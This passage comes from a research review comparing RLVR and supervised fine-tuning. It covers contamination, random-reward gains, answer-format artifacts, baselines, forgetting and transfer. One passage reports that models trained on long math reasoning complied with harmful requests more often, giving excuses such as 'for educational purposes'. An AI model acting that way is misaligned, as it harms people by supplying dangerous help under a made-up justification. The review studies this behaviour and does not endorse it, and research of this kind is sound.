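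The question about 2²⁴ in the table is one of those that leaked. Given its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest and solved it.

Contamination distorts the comparison between RLVR and SFT if one method is better at bringing out memorised answers. RLVR may be able to bring them out even when its rewards contain no information. Contamination does not automatically favour RLVR, though, since SFT can start from the same contaminated model.

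### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual rewards with less and less informative ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
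| The base model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| Chance: any response, half the time | +21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | +13.8 |

Uninformative rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. On that test, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

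Random rewards push a token up as often as down, so one would expect no effect on average. GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance, because beyond its 20% limits it blocks pushes that would take a token further away but not pushes back. Wu and colleagues illustrate the result with two tokens:

- A token with a probability of 0.50 has limits at 0.60 and 0.40. Above 0.60 only downward pushes remain, and below 0.40 only upward ones, so the two effects roughly balance.
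- A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 1.02 and 0.68. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever acts, and it sends the token back up.

Tokens that were already likely therefore become likelier. Shao and colleagues adopted clipping as their explanation in a 2026 revision.

It is less clear which of the model's existing behaviours raised the score. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to write Python code as it reasons, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. But at those rates, using code in every answer would raise accuracy only from 49.4% to 60.9%, little more than half the gain from random rewards.

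Wu and colleagues think that the model was recalling memorised answers. They generated new arithmetic problems and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results support their view, but novelty is not the only difference from MATH-500. The new problems are long calculations with many decimal places, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers.

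In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the models. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probabilities to the answers of MATH-500 questions but lower ones to the text as a whole. Both probabilities fell in Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a group of middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling certain neurons. But they counted every question that went from wrong to right as memorised, so they partly assumed the recall they were trying to show.

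Memorisation probably does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well, but they also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

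A higher score on MATH-500 doesn't show that a Qwen model learned from the verifier's marks, because random rewards also raise the score. The relevant figure is the gain beyond that from random rewards in the same setup, which here is 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained. The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' results with penalties alone, which come from the same base model and from MATH.

### Right answers in the wrong format

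Scoring a model requires a program, called an answer extractor, that finds the final answer in the model's output. Some extractors detect only answers inside a box, and RLVR often trains models to put their answers there. A model's score can therefore rise just because its answers are now in the box.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by RLVR on mathematics. For one ARC question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model with the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes accepts only the second answer. With this extractor, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher than the base model over 500 ARC questions. On the same outputs, the gain was 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which also reads answers stated in the text, and 1.0 point with a third extractor, which recognised still more of the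 base model's answers.

Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 points with public extractors to 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of it came from format. When other language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. Lyu generated all the outputs with new prompts and chose the extractors for each benchmark, so the 82% does not estimate the error in published results. But the result shows that what looks like a large transfer from mathematics to other subjects can be mostly a change of format.

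SFT can also teach a model to use the box if the demonstrations contain it. If they don't, some of RLVR's measured advantage over SFT may come from having trained with the test's format.

### Weak baselines and small tests

Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3% for the same model, with sampling settings tuned for each model. If the score after training stayed the same, the higher baseline would cut the 29-point gain to about 14. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven RL papers and found that most gave starting scores below the official ones. One cause of such differences is the chat template, the markers that frame a conversation. Wu and colleagues found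 that base Qwen models, which had not trained with the template, did much better without it.

Small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, give noisy scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B ten times with different random seeds. This small model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs of the same model will therefore differ by more than 13 points about one time in twenty. Changing the hardware moved another model's score by up to 8 points.

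Some published gains disappeared under repeated testing. Open-RS is a set of three models trained from the DeepSeek model with RL, and its developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the new runs, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, no clear improvement on the DeepSeek model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, also trained from the DeepSeek model with RL, scored higher, at 37.0%.

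Averaging over seeds reduces sampling noise, but scores can still be distorted by contamination and by which 30 questions are on the test. LIMR, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from the base model's 20.7%, but 7.8% on AIME 2025, down from 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. Leaked questions are another possible cause, since the base model, given 60% of a question, could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 questions word for word but none from AIME 2025.

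### When training stops

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions written by a larger model, all with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little or got worse on other tests. Results like this are usually cited as evidence that SFT does not generalise. With eight passes, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.5% to 55.1%.

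Repetition itself seems to help. With the same 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes through about 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. But training can go on too long. After 16 passes at twice the usual learning rate, which was not reduced towards the end, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics. A researcher could therefore make SFT look good or bad at generalising by choosing when to stop training.

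Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score tends to overstate its performance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of questions avoids this.

### Unequal data and compute

The term "SFT" doesn't indicate what the model imitates. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a comparison with RL is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from. Ren and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base scored 77.8% on MATH-500 before training, 95.1% after SFT on the larger model's solutions, and 74.8% after SFT on NuminaMath, a public collection whose solutions they consider low in quality. An RLVR model that scored 85% would therefore beat the model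 trained on NuminaMath but lose to the one trained on the larger model's solutions.

Unequal data also weakens Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that SFT generalises better than RL. Their SFT models learned from long solutions by stronger models, whereas their RL models had to find their own, so the advantage may come from the stronger models' solutions rather than from SFT itself.

Compute is hard to equalise between RLVR and SFT because they use it differently. With eight rollouts per problem, one RLVR pass over 7,500 problems generates 60,000 solutions, whereas SFT might train on 7,500 demonstrations. But producing those demonstrations also takes compute, especially if a large model writes several solutions per problem and a verifier discards the wrong ones. A study can match the number of problems, the number of updates or the total compute, but rarely all three.

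### A checklist for fair comparisons

Hold equal, or state the difference:

- the base model, the training problems and the information available about their solutions;
- the total compute, including the cost of producing demonstrations and rollouts;
- the effort spent on tuning each method, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which should not use the test questions;
- the output limit and the answer extractor at test time, with a prompt that suits each model.

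Report:

- which kind of generalisation each test measures, with the base model's score under its best prompt;
- the questions gained and lost, as well as the net change;
- results on problems newer than the pretraining data, and on more than one model family;
- for RLVR, the gain from random rewards in the same setup;
- how often the extractor finds an answer in each model's output, and the scores under a second extractor;
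- the average and spread over at least ten test runs on small benchmarks, and over several training runs where the budget allows.

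## Does reinforcement learning transfer further than supervised fine-tuning?

In the best-known comparisons, models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) outperform models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks that differ from the training tasks. Much of the gap arises because SFT makes the model worse at those tasks than it was before, so these results are stronger evidence that RL preserves existing abilities than that it adds new ones.

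### Changed rules and changed pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that takes text and images as input, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model is given four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through a city, choosing at each point whether to turn, go forward or stop. Each task has a text version and a version with pictures.

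The prompt states the rules, which differed between training and testing. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. For navigation, training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". Separate visual tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from streets in New York to 18 routes in nine cities.

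For each task, the model was first trained with SFT. One copy of that checkpoint then continued with SFT, while another switched to RL using the PPO algorithm. In the card game, the RL copy received the verifier's feedback after each wrong formula and could try again, up to five times. Its reward also distinguished between types of error, with 5 for a correct formula, −1 for a valid formula with the wrong total, and −3 for most invalid ones.

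The SFT and RL copies got equal compute. Chu and colleagues estimate that each training token takes 6 operations per parameter, that each token handled during sampling takes 2, and that RL in the card game handles about six sampled tokens per training token. RL therefore takes 6 + 6 × 2 = 18 operations per parameter for each training token, so the SFT copy trained on about three times as many tokens.

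| Change between training and test | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, pictures | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, pictures | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

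The rows for direction words count single steps. With pictures, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new words. The percentages for new cities correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 routes.

In all four rule tests, SFT lost more than RL gained. In the text version of the card game, for example, SFT lost 8.1 points and RL gained 3.5. The visual tests are better evidence that the model learned something transferable from RL, since RL's gains there were much larger than SFT's losses.

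The drop to 1.3% on direction words is surprisingly large. "Forward" and "stop" are the same under both rules, so a model whose only error was to keep using compass directions should still have been right on many steps. SFT probably damaged more than the model's choice of words for turning.

Chu and colleagues single out the card game with pictures as the one setting where SFT fell well behind RL on the training rule itself. They ran ten more SFT experiments with other learning rates or with parts of the network frozen, and none exceeded 30%. As SFT continued, the model also got worse at recognising the cards, while RL improved recognition. They suspect that SFT overfitted to the reasoning tokens, which greatly outnumber the tokens naming the cards. The RL model also had an extra incentive, a penalty of 1.5 for misreading a card.

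### What the demonstrations lacked

Each demonstration paired one prompt with an expert's answer, which listed the cards, their values and a correct formula. The answer didn't include a search for the formula or any failed attempts. Every demonstration used the same rule, so a model that ignored the stated rule and always read a king as 10 would fit them all.

RL training also used a single rule, so its reward never penalised this shortcut either. The lack of a second rule therefore cannot by itself explain why only SFT's performance fell. SFT may have made the shortcut easier to learn by training the model to copy finished answers.

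Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and the verifier's messages to the SFT prompts. Performance under the new card values still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself causes the memorisation, rather than its data. This conclusion goes too far, because the new demonstrations still followed one rule. Later critics have disputed it by changing the data further.

RL's advantage also depended on retries. With one attempt per hand, RL improved the score under the new card values by only 0.48 points. With three, five and ten attempts and the same total compute, the gains were 2.15, 2.99 and 5.99 points. A hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so part of what the model learned through RL may have been how to use feedback.

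Finally, when Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text card game, without SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the verifier could not extract an answer. DeepSeek had skipped SFT successfully, but with a different base model. Too much SFT also limited RL, which could not restore performance under the new direction words when it started from a badly overfitted checkpoint.

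### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems with each method. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct final answers. One SFT model learned from solutions with long reasoning and another from solutions written with the thinking mode off. For RLVR, they used GRPO, which needed only the answers.

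Both methods made about one and a half passes through the problems. But RLVR used far more compute, because it sampled 16 solutions to each problem on each pass, more than a million in total.

| Average of four benchmarks | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, thinking off | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
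| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(These averages come from the individual scores. Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for RLVR on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

SFT did transfer to other reasoning tasks, though unevenly. Both SFT models beat RLVR on ACPBench, a set of planning questions. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the SFT model with long reasoning fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RLVR rose to 40.6%.

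The large difference is on tasks that need little reasoning. The same SFT model's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50% on HaluEval, so the model was probably not answering in a form that the scoring program could read. The base model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, which raises the same doubt about the gains there. SFT evidently also taught the model to reason at length. Even when asked to write a resignation email, it filled its reply with words such as "Wait" and "Maybe".

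Huan and colleagues also list 15 other models. By their measure of transfer, all nine SFT models got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models improved. However, all the RL models started from base models, while seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more instruction-following ability to lose. One pair, General-Reasoner, shared a base model and training problems, and it showed the same pattern.

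### Drift in outputs and representations

Huan and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model by comparing its next-token probabilities with the base model's. The KL divergence on instruction-following prompts was 0.283 for SFT with thinking off and 0.019 for RLVR. On MATH-500 it was 0.372 and 0.084, respectively. In one puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 390 tokens in the SFT model's answer had a different rank under the base model, compared with 15 in the RLVR model's answer. The RLVR model's few changes resemble the sparse changes that the Qwen Pilot Team found.

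They also measured drift inside the network. For each layer, they reduced the model's internal activations to the two directions of greatest variation. They then averaged over layers and measured how far the average had moved.

| Model | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, thinking off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
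| RLVR | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

The RLVR model shifted the least internally in every column, but on non-reasoning tasks the size of the shift does not explain the loss in score. On those tasks, the SFT model with long reasoning shifted barely more than the RLVR model but scored 32 points lower. The SFT model with thinking off shifted three times as far and scored higher than the SFT model with long reasoning.

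Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for RLVR. The comparison is not necessarily unfair, because suitable rates differ between the methods, but with a lower rate the SFT model might have drifted less and forgotten less.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with this problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method could reach. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. RL used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code.

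As RL improved accuracy on the new task, scores on the old tasks hardly changed. SFT could reach similar accuracy only by lowering scores on the old tasks. The loss was largest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a large drop on the old tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model. Many different policies can solve a task perfectly, and they argue that RL finds one close to the starting model, while SFT moves toward the demonstrations, however far they are from that model. On the prime-number prompt, the base model gave 23 a probability of 0.30 and 29 a probability of 0.20. Rescaling these to 0.60 and 0.40 gives the closest policy that is always right, with a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from the base model. Policies that always answer 23 or always answer 29 are also always right, but their divergences are 1.20 and 1.61.

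Under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training provably converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting policy. An ordinary gradient step only approximates this. The RLVR step worked out earlier for this prompt raised the ratio of the probability of 23 to that of 29 from 1.50 to 1.58, whereas the closest always-right policy would have left it unchanged.

They tested the explanation on a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The experiment had four steps:

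1. Train the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing.
2. Continue training on the digits alone. RL rewards any digit with the right parity, while SFT uses labels from one arbitrary choice among the correct ones.
3. Measure how much accuracy on clothing falls.
4. Compare the fall with the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits.

RL again caused less forgetting than SFT at the same accuracy, but a given divergence came with the same amount of forgetting with either method. A single curve relating forgetting to divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in weights or internal activations accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

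Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In another test, SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So the target the model learns can matter more than the training method, at least for forgetting.

They also separated two of the differences between RL and SFT, using the chemistry task.

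| Method | Trains on the model's own samples | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| Reward correct samples only | yes | no | low |
| SimPO | no | yes | high |
| SFT | no | no | high |

(SimPO trains the model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, here from outside sources.)

The difference in forgetting came from training on the model's own samples, not from penalizing wrong answers. This contradicts a study by Lai and colleagues, which credits the negative examples. However, the result comes from one task and one small model, and it doesn't show whether a model can tell right answers from near-misses.

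### Challenges to the distance explanation

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its earlier skill than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model in KL divergence. The RL model also preserved more of the attention heads (the network components that carry information between tokens) that supported the earlier task. The two methods were similar at low levels of adaptation. With further training, SFT kept losing the old skill, while RL recovered after an initial drop.

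*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens to which the model gives a low probability while giving a high probability to a different token. SFT data contain many such tokens, but a model's own samples contain few, because unlikely tokens are seldom sampled when another is highly probable. Leaving these tokens out of the SFT loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. This is compatible with the distance explanation, since training on these tokens moves the model far from where it started, but it suggests that a small share of the tokens causes most of the forgetting.

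*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a simple mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one. SFT on the new data alone drives the old behaviour's weight to zero, even though the model could represent both. If some of the training data comes from the old behaviour, its weight after SFT equals its share of the data. RL with a KL penalty preserves the old behaviour, but in this analysis the RL target explicitly includes that behaviour. The result cannot explain Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, because they used no KL penalty.

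The source of the demonstrations matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions used to fine-tune two smaller models. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which comes from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The Qwen SFT model also beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The study attributes the difference to how well the student and teacher models match. But Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so Gemma may also have had more abilities to lose.

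### Larger models and code

The OLMo 2 models that Ye and colleagues tested after SFT and after RLVR also have scores on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Each cell gives the SFT score followed by the RLVR score.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 17.8% / 74.3% | 64.9% / 81.0% | 75.6% / 87.6% |
| GSM8K, pass@8 | 69.1% / 94.3% | 95.2% / 95.4% | 96.3% / 96.5% |
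| GSM-Symbolic, pass@1 | 15.7% / 65.7% | 59.5% / 76.5% | 67.1% / 83.4% |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 42.0% / 40.6% | 44.8% / 45.3% | 53.4% / 54.3% |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 28.3% / 27.1% | 35.3% / 37.4% | 39.8% / 38.1% |

On GSM8K, RLVR's lead with a single attempt shrinks from 57 points to 16 and then 12 as model size increases. With eight attempts, the lead almost disappears in the two larger models. Ye and colleagues conclude that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models, while in large ones it mainly makes correct answers easier to sample.

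The trend depends heavily on the smallest SFT model, whose score of 17.8% is suspiciously low. This model solved 69% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with the 79% expected if it had a 17.8% chance on every problem. Its failures were therefore spread over most problems rather than concentrated on hard ones, as one would expect if it often made slips or missed the required answer format. RLVR's lead on GSM-Symbolic hardly changed between 13 and 32 billion parameters, and on GSM8K RLVR removed nearly half of the SFT model's errors at both sizes.

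The results also only partly support the idea that SFT memorises and RL does not. At 7 billion parameters, the RLVR model scored 5.9 points higher on GSM8K's training questions than on its test questions, a larger gap than the SFT model's 3.7 points. At the two larger model sizes, the SFT model had the larger gap.

Neither method was consistently better at code. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward suits mathematics better than programming. A simpler, likely reason is that OLMo 2 follows Tülu 3's recipe, in which RLVR rewarded mathematics and following checkable instructions, but not code. If so, the programming tests measured transfer from mathematics to code, and there was almost none.

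### Human-looking repairs and working repairs

RLVR can greatly improve programming when the verifier runs unit tests on the code. In an experiment by Damani and colleagues, SFT produced small repairs that often failed, while RLVR produced working rewrites. The 500 test programs came from coding problems outside the training set, so both behaviors carried over to new problems.

One faulty program used the wrong symbol for exponentiation and saved the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing. The SFT model corrected the symbol but left the sorting mistake, so the program still failed. The RLVR model rewrote the program using a different method, which also failed in this case.

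Damani and colleagues also trained a model with both signals. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell human repairs from the model's. A repair earned a reward only if it passed the unit tests, and the reward was proportional to how human the repair looked to the discriminator. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with RLVR, and the edits stayed close in size to human ones.

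Rewarding only human-looking repairs, with the unit tests removed, did not improve accuracy. The model was training on its own samples, so training on them is not enough to teach correctness if the reward measures only resemblance to demonstrations.

### What the comparisons establish

Together, these studies are good evidence that RL, as developers usually run it, damages existing skills less than SFT on solutions from an outside source. The pattern appears in card games, navigation, mathematics and chemistry, and Shenfeld and colleagues found it across many training settings. The evidence that RL teaches more transferable skills is weaker. It is strongest in Chu and colleagues' visual tests and weak in the tests with changed card values. SFT on mathematics also raised scores in other kinds of reasoning.

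The cause of the difference remains open. RL models learned from their own samples, while most SFT models learned from demonstrations by another model or an expert, often with only one rule or one style of answer. In the toy task, SFT on well-chosen labels forgot less than RL, so comparing RL with SFT on ordinary demonstrations cannot show that the cross-entropy loss is the cause.

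## How much of the advantage comes from the training data and loss weights?

Several groups have tested whether ordinary SFT can transfer as well as RL by keeping the cross-entropy loss and changing the demonstrations. Better demonstrations close much of the gap, and in some tests all of it. But in the most closely matched comparison, most of the best demonstrations came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

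### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reused the card game from Chu and colleagues' study, in which every demonstration followed the same rule. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the tests renamed them, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

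After SFT on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored zero on every renamed version. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test whose prompt asked for numbers but whose scoring program accepted only the old words. The Qwen model scored 93% on it, so it could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore a line of the prompt that never changed during training.

The fix was to change that line. Each Sokoban demonstration now named the four moves with random words, and the card demonstrations gave the face cards different values. In other runs, the demonstrations included reasoning before the answer. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

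| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards count as 7 | Cards, face cards count as 11, 12, 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 25% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 84% | 9% | 70% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 22% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 55% | 10% | 87% | 80% |

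Varied prompts fixed the failure on renamed moves but did almost nothing for the results in the last column, which come from the test that Chu and colleagues used. In that test, the new rule also introduces numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. Reasoning did improve results on that test, even when all the demonstrations used a single rule.

However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, keeping only its correct solutions. The RL baseline was also weak. In Sokoban it earned full reward only for choosing the same move as the expert, so other good moves counted as errors, and the Llama version reached just 43% on the training puzzles. Lin and colleagues did not run RL with varied prompts, and they picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. The experiment is good evidence that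 SFT can teach a model to follow a changed rule, but much weaker evidence that SFT does this better than RL.

### Training length, solution quality and model size

The dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw in scores outside mathematics cast doubt on one of the main results in favour of RL. Huan and colleagues trained the same base model, on solutions by the same teacher, for only about one and a half passes, so they may well have measured it during the dip. The dip also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant and in a model from IBM's Granite family, so it isn't peculiar to one training recipe.

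Answer length is a useful sign of the model's stage in this process. Answers grew sharply longer early in training, as the model tried one unproductive approach after another, and became shorter as accuracy recovered.

Ren and colleagues also changed the solutions while keeping the loss and training schedule the same. Three of their datasets use the same 20,480 mathematics problems, and the fourth uses Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The scores are for Qwen3-14B-Base.

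| Demonstrations | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning by Qwen3-32B | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, final summary only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

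Training on one set of short solutions rather than another set for the same problems changed the programming score by 20 points. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, because the NuminaMath solutions often skip steps. But the better set consists of summaries written by Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same model family as the student, so familiar wording may be part of the reason.

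More surprisingly, training on Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised the MATH-500 score by 14 points, more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. The game teaches hardly any mathematics, so the model probably picked up habits such as checking its work and backtracking from dead ends, which it could apply to mathematics it had already learned. This requires a capable base model. InternLM2.5-20B, which started from much lower scores, gained less than a point on MATH-500 from the same data. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the long solutions, the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) gained little or got worse on every benchmark and kept writing overlong answers.

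Some unwelcome behavior also transferred, as the models complied with harmful requests more often after training on long mathematical reasoning. For one model, its reasoning produced an excuse such as "for educational purposes" in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training on the summaries alone and 6% before training.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same base model, problems, and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general skills were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because total compute differed. The SFT model also had a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while the GRPO model had only a verifier.

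### Matching the number of rollouts

A fairer comparison would use as much text for SFT as for RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and about 17,000 mathematics problems. RL training, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, raised the average on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

For SFT they tried solutions from two sources, the larger Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained model itself, and increased the amount in stages:

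1. One correct solution for nearly every problem, about 15,000 in total.
2. One correct solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000.
3. As many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, 39,623 in total.
4. The same 39,623 plus 98,641 wrong solutions, which equals the total number of rollouts in RL.

The second dataset was smaller than the first but gave better transfer. The average with the third came close to RL's. The table shows the first and last stages.

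| SFT data | From Qwen3-14B | From the RL-trained model | Best mixture of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct solution per problem | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 (70% from the RL-trained model) |
| All 138,264 solutions, right and wrong | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 (90% from the RL-trained model) |

SFT and RL are roughly tied in Hou and colleagues' results, although they conclude that SFT can generalise better. The best SFT mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, which is about the size of the sampling error in that difference, and it was chosen from several mixtures that were each trained only once. In a second experiment, with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

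The tie also depends on RL having been run first. When SFT used the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, it finished seven points behind RL. The experiment therefore shows that training with cross-entropy can transfer what a model learned through RL, including what helps in other subjects. Shenfeld and colleagues had found something similar for forgetting. The experiment does not show that a developer could have skipped RL. As Li and Liu put it, a model cannot discover a behaviour through the supervised loss if the demonstrations contain no example of it.

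The RL-trained model's solutions have two advantages over Qwen3-14B's. They are closer to what the student would write, and RL has already improved them. Hou and colleagues' design can't separate the effects of these two advantages, so a useful control would be SFT on correct solutions from the base model, before any RL.

Their results also conflict with those of Ren and colleagues, who got better results from repeating a small dataset. At roughly equal compute, three passes through the 39,623 correct solutions transferred worse than one pass through all 138,264. Perhaps a student needs several passes to learn from a much stronger teacher's long solutions, but not from the solutions of a closely related model.

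### Wrong solutions as demonstrations

Results on the fourth dataset count against the view that a model must learn to reject errors. Transfer improved even though over 70% of the dataset's solutions end in a wrong answer and SFT made all of them more likely.

This is probably because most of the text in a failed solution is sound. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade the intermediate steps of 10,000 wrong solutions from each dataset. The first judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the second in 82%. A manual check of 200 verdicts from each grader found 3 mistakes by the first and 15 by the second. Training on Misra and colleagues' damaged solutions did much more harm, but the errors in those solutions followed a pattern.

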